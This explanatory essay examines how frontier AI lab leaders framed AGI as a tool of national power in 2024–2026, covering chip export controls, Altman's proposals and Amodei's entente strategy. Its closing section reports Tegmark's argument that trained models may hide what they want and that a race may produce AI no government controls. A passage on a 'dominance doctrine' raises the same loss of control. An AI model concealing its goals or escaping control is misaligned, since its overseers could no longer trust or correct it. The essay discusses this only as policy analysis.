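# How Frontier AI Leaders Framed AGI as an Instrument of National Power, 2024–2025

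## Background on AGI, advanced chips and the language of security

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that could do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. In 2024 and 2025, the heads of three companies trying to build it wrote publicly about it as something that would help decide which countries hold power. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a US-led coalition behind "democratic AI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an alliance of democracies with military superiority, and tight limits on chip sales to China. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind mostly argued for international scientific cooperation, though he also signed a statement that democracies should lead. All three wrote while the US government was settling its AI policy, and their companies stood to gain or lose from the result.

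OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit and released ChatGPT in 2022. Amodei led research at OpenAI before he left and started Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. All three companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Talk of a race to AGI is older than these texts, but it used to be about competing projects rather than countries. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to start helping it. The Charter doesn't name any country.

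### What each of them means by AGI

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman has since described it more loosely. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" as people had traditionally understood it, TIME reported. A month later, in *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. This is a less demanding definition, because matching people in many fields is easier than outperforming them at most paid work. The term also had contractual consequences, and Altman added a footnote saying he did not mean to alter the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

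Hassabis has the strictest definition of the three. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in January 2025 that AGI is a system able to exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". In a later interview with Big Technology, Kantrowitz's newsletter, he stressed the "all" and objected to turning AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain". He was answering a question about Altman, who had called the term under-defined.

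In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei complained that the term AGI had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype", and wrote of "powerful AI" instead. He meant a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could direct robots and laboratory equipment. The chips used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. He summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

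A forecast of AGI by a given year could come true on Altman's 2025 wording and fail on Hassabis's. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that such vagueness is useful to the people who promote AGI, because nobody can check a grand promise that has no clear test, so it keeps attracting money and political attention. This criticism applies more to Altman than to Amodei, whose list is specific enough to turn out false. But Amodei hedged on the date, writing that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

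### Why AGI might shift power between states

What a state can do in weapons research, intelligence or industry is limited by its supply of skilled people, who take decades to raise and train. Powerful AI would loosen that limit. By Amodei's figures, a million copies of such a system, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, would do 10 to 100 million person-years of expert work in a year. A government with access to them could assign some to missile design and others to breaking into foreign networks, and still have many left for manufacturing and medicine.

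Leopold Aschenbrenner, who headed no lab, published the best-known version of this argument. According to Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He therefore also had a financial stake in the forecast. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay series published that June, based its forecast on trend lines. It estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold. Over four years, such gains had taken OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner compared to going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump of that size made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then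 do AI research, make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on national power, Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

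Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War analogy offers no evidence on the most important question, which is whether a technological lead can beat a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner believed that it could, but he had to rely on conjecture about sensors that could find the quietest submarines and swarms of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage missiles.

Aschenbrenner also defended racing on safety grounds, which made it look like the cautious option. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it checking whether its systems were under control, while a country only two months ahead would have no time to stop. He called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", since either side could break out of it too easily, and concluded that the main hope was an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead.

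*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine" and sets out its steps. First, AI automates AI research, so the leader's advantage compounds. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defenses, which let it easily disarm its rivals or threaten to. The doctrine assumes that the operators can keep control of a superintelligent system. If they can't, the winner of the race has built a system nobody controls, and the doctrine becomes what the paper calls the "extinction doctrine".

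Even if the AI stays under control, the argument that a lead would feed on itself has weaknesses. The lead would have to stay secret, and Aschenbrenner thought security at the American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished model. In the same essay that describes the country of geniuses, Amodei listed things that more intelligence cannot speed up much, such as physical experiments and building hardware. Weapons programs need both. He also expected AI that improves AI to have a smaller effect than readers might imagine. By January 2026 he was more alarmed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned of a "runaway advantage" for whoever led. He asked readers to picture 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, able to take ten mental steps for every one of ours, and wrote that a competent adviser might call it "the single most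 serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

Companies and people, as well as states, could hold such power. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) described the choice as between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralized way.

### Compute, chips and export controls

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which means that each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in spending. The chips that train a model can then run it, and their number determines how many copies can run at once.

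Few firms can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can pressure these firms can hold back a rival's whole industry. Export controls, which restrict the sale abroad of advanced chips and the machines that make them, are based on this idea.

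On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a license for sales to China of chips that combined high processing performance with very fast links to other chips. The same rules restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a license. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links that it could legally sell to China. On October 17, 2023, the department extended the rules to cover such chips. It dropped the test of link speed and set thresholds for total performance and for performance per unit of chip area. It also extended the license requirement to dozens more countries through which chips might reach China.

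People who agree about the race disagree about how much restricting China's access to chips achieves. Amodei, writing in 2026, called chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". Aschenbrenner expected electric power to be the tighter limit, and in a decade China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. China could also already make 7-nanometer chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and by his estimate Huawei's Ascend 910B gave only two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. Their views are closer than they sound, because Aschenbrenner conceded that nobody knew how many 7-nanometer chips China could make, and Amodei's argument is about quantity. He put China several years behind in mass production and thought powerful AI would probably arrive within those years.

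Altman's figures also imply that the controls delay China rather than stop it. He estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. If China shared in those savings, it could spend a tenth of America's current budget next year and get as much AI use as America gets today. A delay of about a year matters a great deal only if a short lead is decisive, so the argument for chip controls as a way to win depends on the argument about decisive leads.

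### Securitization

International relations scholars use the term "securitization" for speech that turns a policy question into a matter of survival. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory. In this theory, however dangerous an issue is, it becomes a security issue only if someone presents it as a threat to the existence of something valued and asks for measures that go beyond normal politics. This is a "securitizing move", and it succeeds when an audience with the power to grant those measures accepts the claim.

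The theory yields five questions for any text about AGI and national power:

- Who is the speaker, and with what authority?
- What is the threat?
- What needs protection?
- What exceptional measure does the speaker want?
- Which audience has to accept it, and does it?

The answers show whether a speaker is asking for emergency powers or doing ordinary lobbying in dramatic language, a difference that is easy to miss when a company's chief executive writes about the fate of democracy. They do not show whether the threat is real, because a speaker can securitize a real danger or an imaginary one.

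Aschenbrenner's essay is close to a textbook case of security framing. He presents superintelligence in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party as a threat to "the free world's very survival" and argues that the state must take charge. But he lacked an audience with the power to put it in charge. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of the essay's forecasts, Dubach found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls ran against the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

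Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar demand. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to and acquiring AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

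The commission named its proposal after the Manhattan Project, a secret state program with its own laboratories and factories, but its concrete requests were more modest. It wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies, which obliges contractors to fill those orders before others. Its definition of AGI was muddled because it set two different thresholds. The systems would be "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second threshold is higher and nearer to what Aschenbrenner called superintelligence.

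The recommendation also does not name the rival the United States would be racing. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, by the research organization GovAI, describes the goal as AGI "before China" and treats the recommendation, the Stargate project and President Trump's order of January 23, 2025 as signs of one policy. These events and the lab heads' own texts fell within about a year.

| Date | Event |
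|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* |
| July 2024 | Altman's op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI appears in the *Washington Post* |
| October 2024 | Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, with his proposal for a coalition of democracies |
| November 19, 2024 | The commission recommends a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI program |
| January 20, 2025 | Donald Trump takes office; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
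| January 21, 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers in the United States |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump orders a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" |
| Late January 2025 | Amodei answers DeepSeek's success with an essay in favor of chip export controls |
| February 2025 | Hassabis co-signs a Google statement that democracies should lead in AI |
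| March 2025 | The labs send Washington their proposals for the AI Action Plan |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes the plan |

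## Sam Altman's July 2024 op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI

On July 25, 2024, the *Washington Post* published Altman's op-ed *Who will control the future of AI?* It appeared the month after Aschenbrenner's essays and a little over three months before the presidential election. Altman wrote for a general audience, comparing AI to electricity and the internet and never using the term AGI. In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, he complained that Washington was not taking AI seriously enough and said OpenAI would work with whoever won the election.

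### Two futures

Altman described two possible worlds. In one, the United States and its allies build AI that spreads its benefits and opens access to them. In the other, authoritarian nations or movements use AI "to cement and expand their power". "There is no third option", he wrote. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) quoted this passage at length. To show that America's rivals wanted the lead, Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would "become the ruler of the world", and China's aim to lead in AI by 2030. Both date from 2017, and neither was about AGI.

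He then predicted that authoritarian governments, if they led in AI, would keep its scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. He said they would also force American and other companies to hand over user data, find new ways of spying on their own citizens, and build "next-generation cyberweapons" to use against other countries.

Some of these harms don't depend on which country leads in AI. A government can use models a year or two behind the best to watch its own citizens or write malware, so an American lead would not stop it. A government can also use the size of its market to force foreign companies to share data, and Altman didn't explain what a lead in AI would add to that power.

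Altman's prediction that authoritarian countries would hoard the benefits has held up poorly so far. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone could download and run it. By July 2026 Amodei was calling for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that helped China develop powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Beijing could still order Chinese companies to stop publishing their models.

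A bigger gap is that the two-worlds picture holds only if the leader in AI can set the terms for everyone else. Aschenbrenner at least argued for this, with his forecast of AI that automates AI research and his Gulf War analogy. Altman did not, and his own comparisons suggest the opposite. He compared AI to electricity, which democracies and dictatorships both have. The United States spent "decades at the center of the digital revolution", as he wrote, but China built its own censored internet during that time.

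### Four tasks for government and industry

Altman said the United States had to "get four big things right". Most of the work would fall to government.

| Task | What companies would do | What government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Build defenses that stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data | Develop these defenses jointly with the companies, as fast as possible |
| Infrastructure | Build data centers and power plants in public-private partnerships | Work with companies on "significantly larger quantities" of both |
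| Commercial diplomacy | Nothing specific | Clarify export controls and foreign investment rules, and decide which chips, data and code can go into data centers abroad |
| Global norms | Nothing specific | Help create new international bodies, talk to China, and make sure poorer countries have a role |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, so a lab whose weights are stolen loses most of its lead.

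Altman was most emphatic about infrastructure, which he called "destiny". He promised it would create jobs nationwide, and told Axios that state governments also had to do more to provide power, water and manufacturing. He was vaguer about exports. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described him as urging more export controls, but he asked only for "clarity" about how the government would apply them, which any company that sells abroad would want whether the rules were strict or loose.

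The companies' part is to protect their own secrets with the government's help and to expand with its support, both of which they would want to do anyway. None of the four tasks would require a company to test a model before release, report an accident or allow inspections.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that advocates for AI safety laws, made this complaint the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware". He wrote that Altman wanted no immediate regulation, only investments that would benefit his business, and made only "vague suggestions" about an international organization in the distant future. Green-Lowe agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls, but thought these measures were insufficient and wanted Congress to write rules rather than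 defer to industry.

Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion". He said companies in every emerging technology sector now tell Washington that their sector is essential to American power and therefore deserves a subsidy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that Altman had left out how AI's electricity use would affect the climate. She also found it ironic that he worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies, but not about AI companies taking it from the people who created it.

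Altman's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong. The United States might need more power plants for AI whoever profits from them, and good security at the labs would also keep dangerous models away from criminals. But Green-Lowe was right that the op-ed's proposals would put no new limits on OpenAI. Altman had proposed some such limits the year before.

### The 2023 proposal for an international authority

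In May 2023, Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that because superintelligence might pose an "existential risk", the world could not just be reactive.

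They wanted the leading projects to coordinate and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of, or everyone could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improved each year.

They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Companies could start by adopting some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would be exempt.

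Like OpenAI's 2018 Charter, the 2023 post named no country. It treated the technology itself as the danger and called for mandatory inspection of every leading lab, including OpenAI. Altman's 2024 op-ed treated authoritarian governments as the danger, described an IAEA for AI as "just one potential model" for setting norms, and dropped the proposed limit on annual progress. In 2023 he and his co-authors had wanted an authority to track compute and energy use to find projects that needed inspecting, but by 2024 he wanted the United States to build as much computing and energy capacity as it could.

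Altman still wanted the new norms to have "a particular focus" on safety, but his emphasis had changed. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described the same shift across the top AI companies, from "begging for regulation and warning of dangers" to explaining how to beat China.

In September 2026, Altman said that after testifying to Congress in 2023 he had expected it to pass a "basic framework" for advanced AI, which it never did, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Disappointment with Congress could explain why he stopped asking for regulation, but not why he replaced uncontrolled AI with China and Russia as the main threat.

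### Dialogue with China

The last task on Altman's list complicated his claim that there were only two futures. He wrote that agreeing on global norms would "require us to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue".

This need not be a contradiction, because rivals can compete for the lead and still agree on some rules. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building up their nuclear arsenals when the IAEA began work in 1957. Altman may have meant only that democracies should be ahead while they negotiate.

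Altman's proposal for an IAEA for AI contradicts his claim that the only options are democratic and authoritarian AI. It roughly describes a third option, in which China and the United States both have advanced AI and both accept inspections. He can still make a weaker claim, that the rules will be better if democracies are ahead when governments write them. This is plausible, but it makes the lead a bargaining advantage, and losing it would set democracies back without ending the free world.

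It is also unclear how much cooperation Altman wanted, because the bodies he suggested do very different things. The IAEA sends inspectors, sometimes to countries hostile to the United States. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), another of his examples, coordinates the internet's domain names and does no inspections. It does offer a precedent for temporary American leadership, since the US government set it up in 1998 and gave up its supervisory contract in 2016. Altman also suggested linking the AI safety institutes of countries such as Japan and Britain, and creating an investment fund that countries could use to expand their computing capacity if they promised to follow "democratic AI protocols". It would be hard for China to join such a group, though it could still hold talks with it.

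Two years later, governments had formed rival groups, but these did not follow Altman's division between democracies and authoritarian states. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count 29 countries that signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Kazakhstan, which is not a democracy, belongs to the American initiative. All 193 UN member states also took part in a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. Altman's two-way division fits the distribution of computing power better than it fits diplomacy. According to the same briefing, the United States has about 75% and China about 15% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

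### Whose AI counts as democratic

At the start of the op-ed, Altman described a democratic future as one in which AI would spread benefits and open access. Near the end, he used "democratic" to describe who builds AI. He wrote that "democratic AI has a lead over authoritarian AI" because the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to innovate. This only makes sense if AI counts as democratic when it comes from American firms. He didn't discuss what voters, legislatures or courts should decide about AI.

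If an American agency used an American model to spy on Americans, the AI would still be democratic in the sense of who built it. Judged by how people govern it, though, this would be one of the abuses that Altman expected from dictatorships. His list of harms suggests that he would object, but his use of "democratic" gives him no grounds for objecting.

In 2023, Altman and his co-authors had used "democratic" differently. They wrote that "people around the world should democratically decide" the limits on AI systems, which would presumably have given people in China a say, and admitted that they didn't yet know how to design such a process. By 2024, the word referred to one group of countries. In March 2025, OpenAI gave the White House a fuller definition of democratic AI, which included preventing governments from using AI tools to amass power.

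### Whether an American lead would benefit everyone

Even if the United States leads, other countries benefit only if American companies offer them the technology and the American government allows it. The companies have a commercial reason to sell abroad, at least to customers who can pay. The investment fund Altman proposed could help poorer countries, but he didn't say how large it would be or who would pay into it.

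The government's willingness to share AI looked doubtful in June 2026, when the Trump administration cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, over security concerns, as Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported. The cutoff applied to foreign access in general, not just to hostile states, though Anthropic restored Fable within weeks. An American lead therefore lets Washington decide whether other countries get access to AI, and it may refuse.

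Two of the plan's aims also conflicted. Altman wanted labs to guard their model weights against theft, but he also wanted "open-sourced models" to be readily available to developers in coalition countries. Once weights are public, anyone can download them, including Chinese labs. Labs could meet both aims by publishing their weaker models and keeping the best ones closed, but Altman didn't say this.

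Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had taken a different position two days earlier in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He too saw China as an adversary and wanted the United States to stay ahead. But he thought closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies were good, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies had poor security. In a passage that the technology writer M.G. Siegler reproduced, Zuckerberg predicted that if all models were closed, "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries" would have the leading ones, while startups, universities and small businesses would miss out. He expected the United States to keep a "sustainable first-mover advantage" through an open ecosystem, with its leading companies working closely with the government and allies.

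Altman and Zuckerberg disagree mostly about whether labs can protect their weights. If they can't, secrecy keeps models from Americans and allies but not from China. Aschenbrenner also thought the labs' security was poor, but concluded that they should improve it. Zuckerberg also treats imperfect security too much like no security. A theft takes time and can fail, while a published model is available to everyone at once, so even mediocre security might preserve a lead of some months, which may or may not be decisive. Altman's and Zuckerberg's positions both suited their companies. OpenAI sells access to its models, while Meta earns its money from advertising and loses little by giving models away.

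Zuckerberg has since wavered. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025). By August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models and said the goal should be to make American ones the best in the world, according to Fortune (2026).

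### The 2026 proposal for a US-led forum

Altman returned to the idea of an international body in February 2026, when he told a summit in India that the world might need something like an IAEA for AI, Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. In May, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, went further and said the company would support a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. He suggested it could be built by connecting the US government's AI testing center with safety institutes abroad, which was close to Altman's 2024 proposal. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) noted that White House officials had already indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

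China's place in the plan soon became less clear. At the G7 summit in June, Altman called for a forum to set "globally accepted standards" for testing, according to Capacity. Lehane told reporters afterwards that the forum would be a space "for the different democratic countries" to work together.

In the *Financial Times* on July 1, 2026, Altman proposed "a US-led international forum" that would set standards and provide impartial analysis of AI systems' capabilities and risks. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wanted the forum to act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressures that could lead to "unsafe racing". His models were aviation safety rules, international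 financial standards and, again, the IAEA.

This remedy extends the one in the 2024 op-ed. The United States would still lead, and other countries would still be rewarded for following the rules, but now with access to the models rather than money for computing capacity. Lehane made the continuity explicit two weeks later in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), where he connected the forum to a "US-led democratic AI stack".

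But by 2026 Altman had revised his account of the danger. In 2024 he argued that the labs needed protection from foreign hackers and that the United States needed to move faster. In 2026 he argued that the labs needed oversight, partly because racing could make them careless. He had also changed what he meant by "democratic". "Citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", he wrote in the *Financial Times* (quoted in Reece, 2026). This standard concerns how people govern AI, so even an American company could fail to meet it.

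In September he took the same message to the UN Security Council. According to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026), he said that no "person or company or country" should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. He also denied that OpenAI was in a race that forced it to make rash decisions, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Both statements are hard to reconcile with his claim that there is "no third option".

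The forum would still need some way to enforce its standards. SiliconANGLE pointed out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centers where labs train their models. The 2023 post had proposed tracking compute and energy use, which would partly address this. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler called the companies' proposal "obviously self-serving" but thought governments should accept it with changes. He wanted penalties and a role for governments and civil society. His precedents were international money-laundering standards, under which countries that don't comply are blacklisted, and bank capital rules, which national regulators enforce. In 2026 OpenAI moved some way toward this at home by calling for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", which is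 much closer to what Green-Lowe had asked for two years earlier.

A US-led forum also needs a US government that wants to lead it. On September 21, 2026, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, with a section headed "The United States should lead". The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

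## Dario Amodei's entente strategy of October 2024

Less than three months after Altman's op-ed, Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* how a lead in AI would let democracies set the terms for everyone else, which Altman had not explained. Most of the essay describes what powerful AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs of the fourth part, "Peace and governance", and Amodei introduced it as his "current guess".

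### Why democracies would need the upper hand

Amodei expected AI to improve health wherever it spread, but he saw "no strong reason" to expect the same for peace or democracy, because AI can help both sides of a conflict. If anything, he thought autocrats might gain more, because AI would improve their propaganda and surveillance. He also listed earlier hopes that had failed: American policymakers had expected trade to liberalize China, and many people had expected the internet to weaken dictators.

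Amodei concluded that democracies must have "the upper hand" when powerful AI arrives, both to stop authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. The second aim goes well beyond self-defense. A balance of power might deter China from attacking anyone, but a coalition that wants to change how China treats its own citizens needs far more leverage.

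His plan for getting that leverage, the "entente strategy", works in five steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply chain for AI and scales up quickly.
2. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
3. It uses the resulting lead to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick.
4. It offers the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to more and more countries, which in exchange support its strategy of promoting democracy.
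5. As the coalition grows, its worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off accepting the same bargain. They would "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

Amodei wrote that the lead could be temporary. He hoped that democracies would use it to build an advantage that lasted.

He also wanted democracies to win "the information war" by offering people AI services that their governments could not block. His example was Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's hold on the public. Amodei imagined an AI version of Popović, more skilled than any human, "in everyone's pocket". This makes the bargain much less attractive to a dictator, because accepting it would bring new medicines and faster growth but might also give citizens expert help in overthrowing him. Amodei didn't offer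 to withhold that help from governments that cooperated.

### "Atoms for Peace" and an "eternal 1991"

Amodei compared his proposal to share AI's benefits with cooperating countries to Atoms for Peace, the program President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States gave other countries research reactors, fuel and training for civilian use in exchange for promises not to use them to build weapons. The program led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

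Atoms for Peace is a good comparison for how a coalition might attract neutral countries, but a poor one for how it might win over its main rival. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear bomb four months before Eisenhower's speech, and it kept competing, soon exporting reactors of its own. Atoms for Peace also spread knowledge that some countries later used for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water.

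If all went well, the strategy would lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and Francis Fukuyama had recently argued that liberal democracy was the final form of government. Amodei admitted earlier in the same section that Fukuyama's prediction had not come true. American dominance after 1991 did not stop China's rise, and Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons. For a new period of dominance to last forever, AI would have to give the leading countries something they lacked after 1991.

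The name "entente" has a less encouraging history. The best-known entente joined Britain and France with autocratic Russia, and the bloc's rivalry with Germany and Austria-Hungary ended in the First World War.

In a footnote, Amodei credited the name "entente strategy" to "a forthcoming paper from RAND", the research organization that has advised the US military since the 1940s, and said the paper set out roughly the same plan. RAND appears never to have published a paper with that title. It has published other work on the subject. For example, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies without presenting any of them as the answer. Several RAND researchers have since argued against central parts of the entente idea. The footnote therefore gives the strategy more authority than RAND's published work supports.

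Without the paper, the case for the strategy rests on Amodei's few paragraphs, which depend on four assumptions:

- The coalition can win a lead and keep it long enough to use it.
- The people who build powerful AI can control it.
- Rivals who fall behind will bargain rather than retaliate.
- The members of the coalition will stay democratic.

### Whether the lead would last

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he didn't think chip controls could hold China back for "anything more than a few years", because China would eventually build its own chips. So the coalition would have to make its lead permanent within those few years.

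AI that improves AI could give the coalition a durable advantage, but in 2024 Amodei expected this effect to be modest, so his hope for such an advantage had little support. His 2026 warning about a "runaway advantage" fits the strategy better, but it also makes the strategy more frightening to everyone outside the coalition.

The other way would be to turn the lead into overwhelming military force. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compared a country with powerful AI fighting one three years behind to World War II Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

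The Marines, however, had ships, rifles and aircraft that American factories had already built. Geniuses in a data center would have only designs, and China already makes most of the world's commercial drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) made a similar objection to a later Amodei essay. He asked which capabilities the leader would lead in, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics should stop mattering. He agreed with Amodei that the United States could not stop while China continued, but thought the step from a better model to military domination was "more asserted than demonstrated".

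Nuclear weapons are the hardest problem for this strategy, as they were for Aschenbrenner's. Amodei didn't discuss them in his 2024 proposal, but in January 2026 he gave reasons why a nuclear deterrent might fail against powerful AI. The AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also call the defender's bluff, because it is unclear whether a government would start a nuclear war to stop a swarm of drones. Amodei didn't claim to know that any of this would work, but he wrote that the stakes were too high to rely on deterrence.

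This is a sensible reason for democracies to worry about being behind, but it doesn't show that they could count on beating a nuclear power if they were ahead. A defender can justify precautions even if its deterrent has only a small chance of failing, but a coalition that plans to force concessions needs to be fairly sure that its opponent's deterrent will fail.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue instead that expecting an "overwhelming and enduring" first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. Their model is the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive coming second for a while. If one country can do that, so can its rivals,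 and a lead of a few years would give the leader much less of an advantage than Amodei hoped.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, responded to Amodei within days, calling the entente strategy a delusion. He argued that a race to AGI is a "suicide race" that both sides lose as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

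Max Tegmark read Amodei's phrase "scaling quickly" as a euphemism for racing to build AGI. He argued that if the West races, China will too, and both will neglect safety to save time. Because researchers are making faster progress on building AGI than on controlling it, he expected the race to probably end with a machine that neither government controls. He thought the result would be closer to an eternal 1984 with a non-human Big Brother than to the "eternal 1991" Amodei hoped for.

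Tegmark's argument depends mainly on his claim about control. As evidence, he said that companies mostly train models not to say harmful things, rather than not to want them, and that this may produce models that hide what they want. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and thought that research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling one of these systems.

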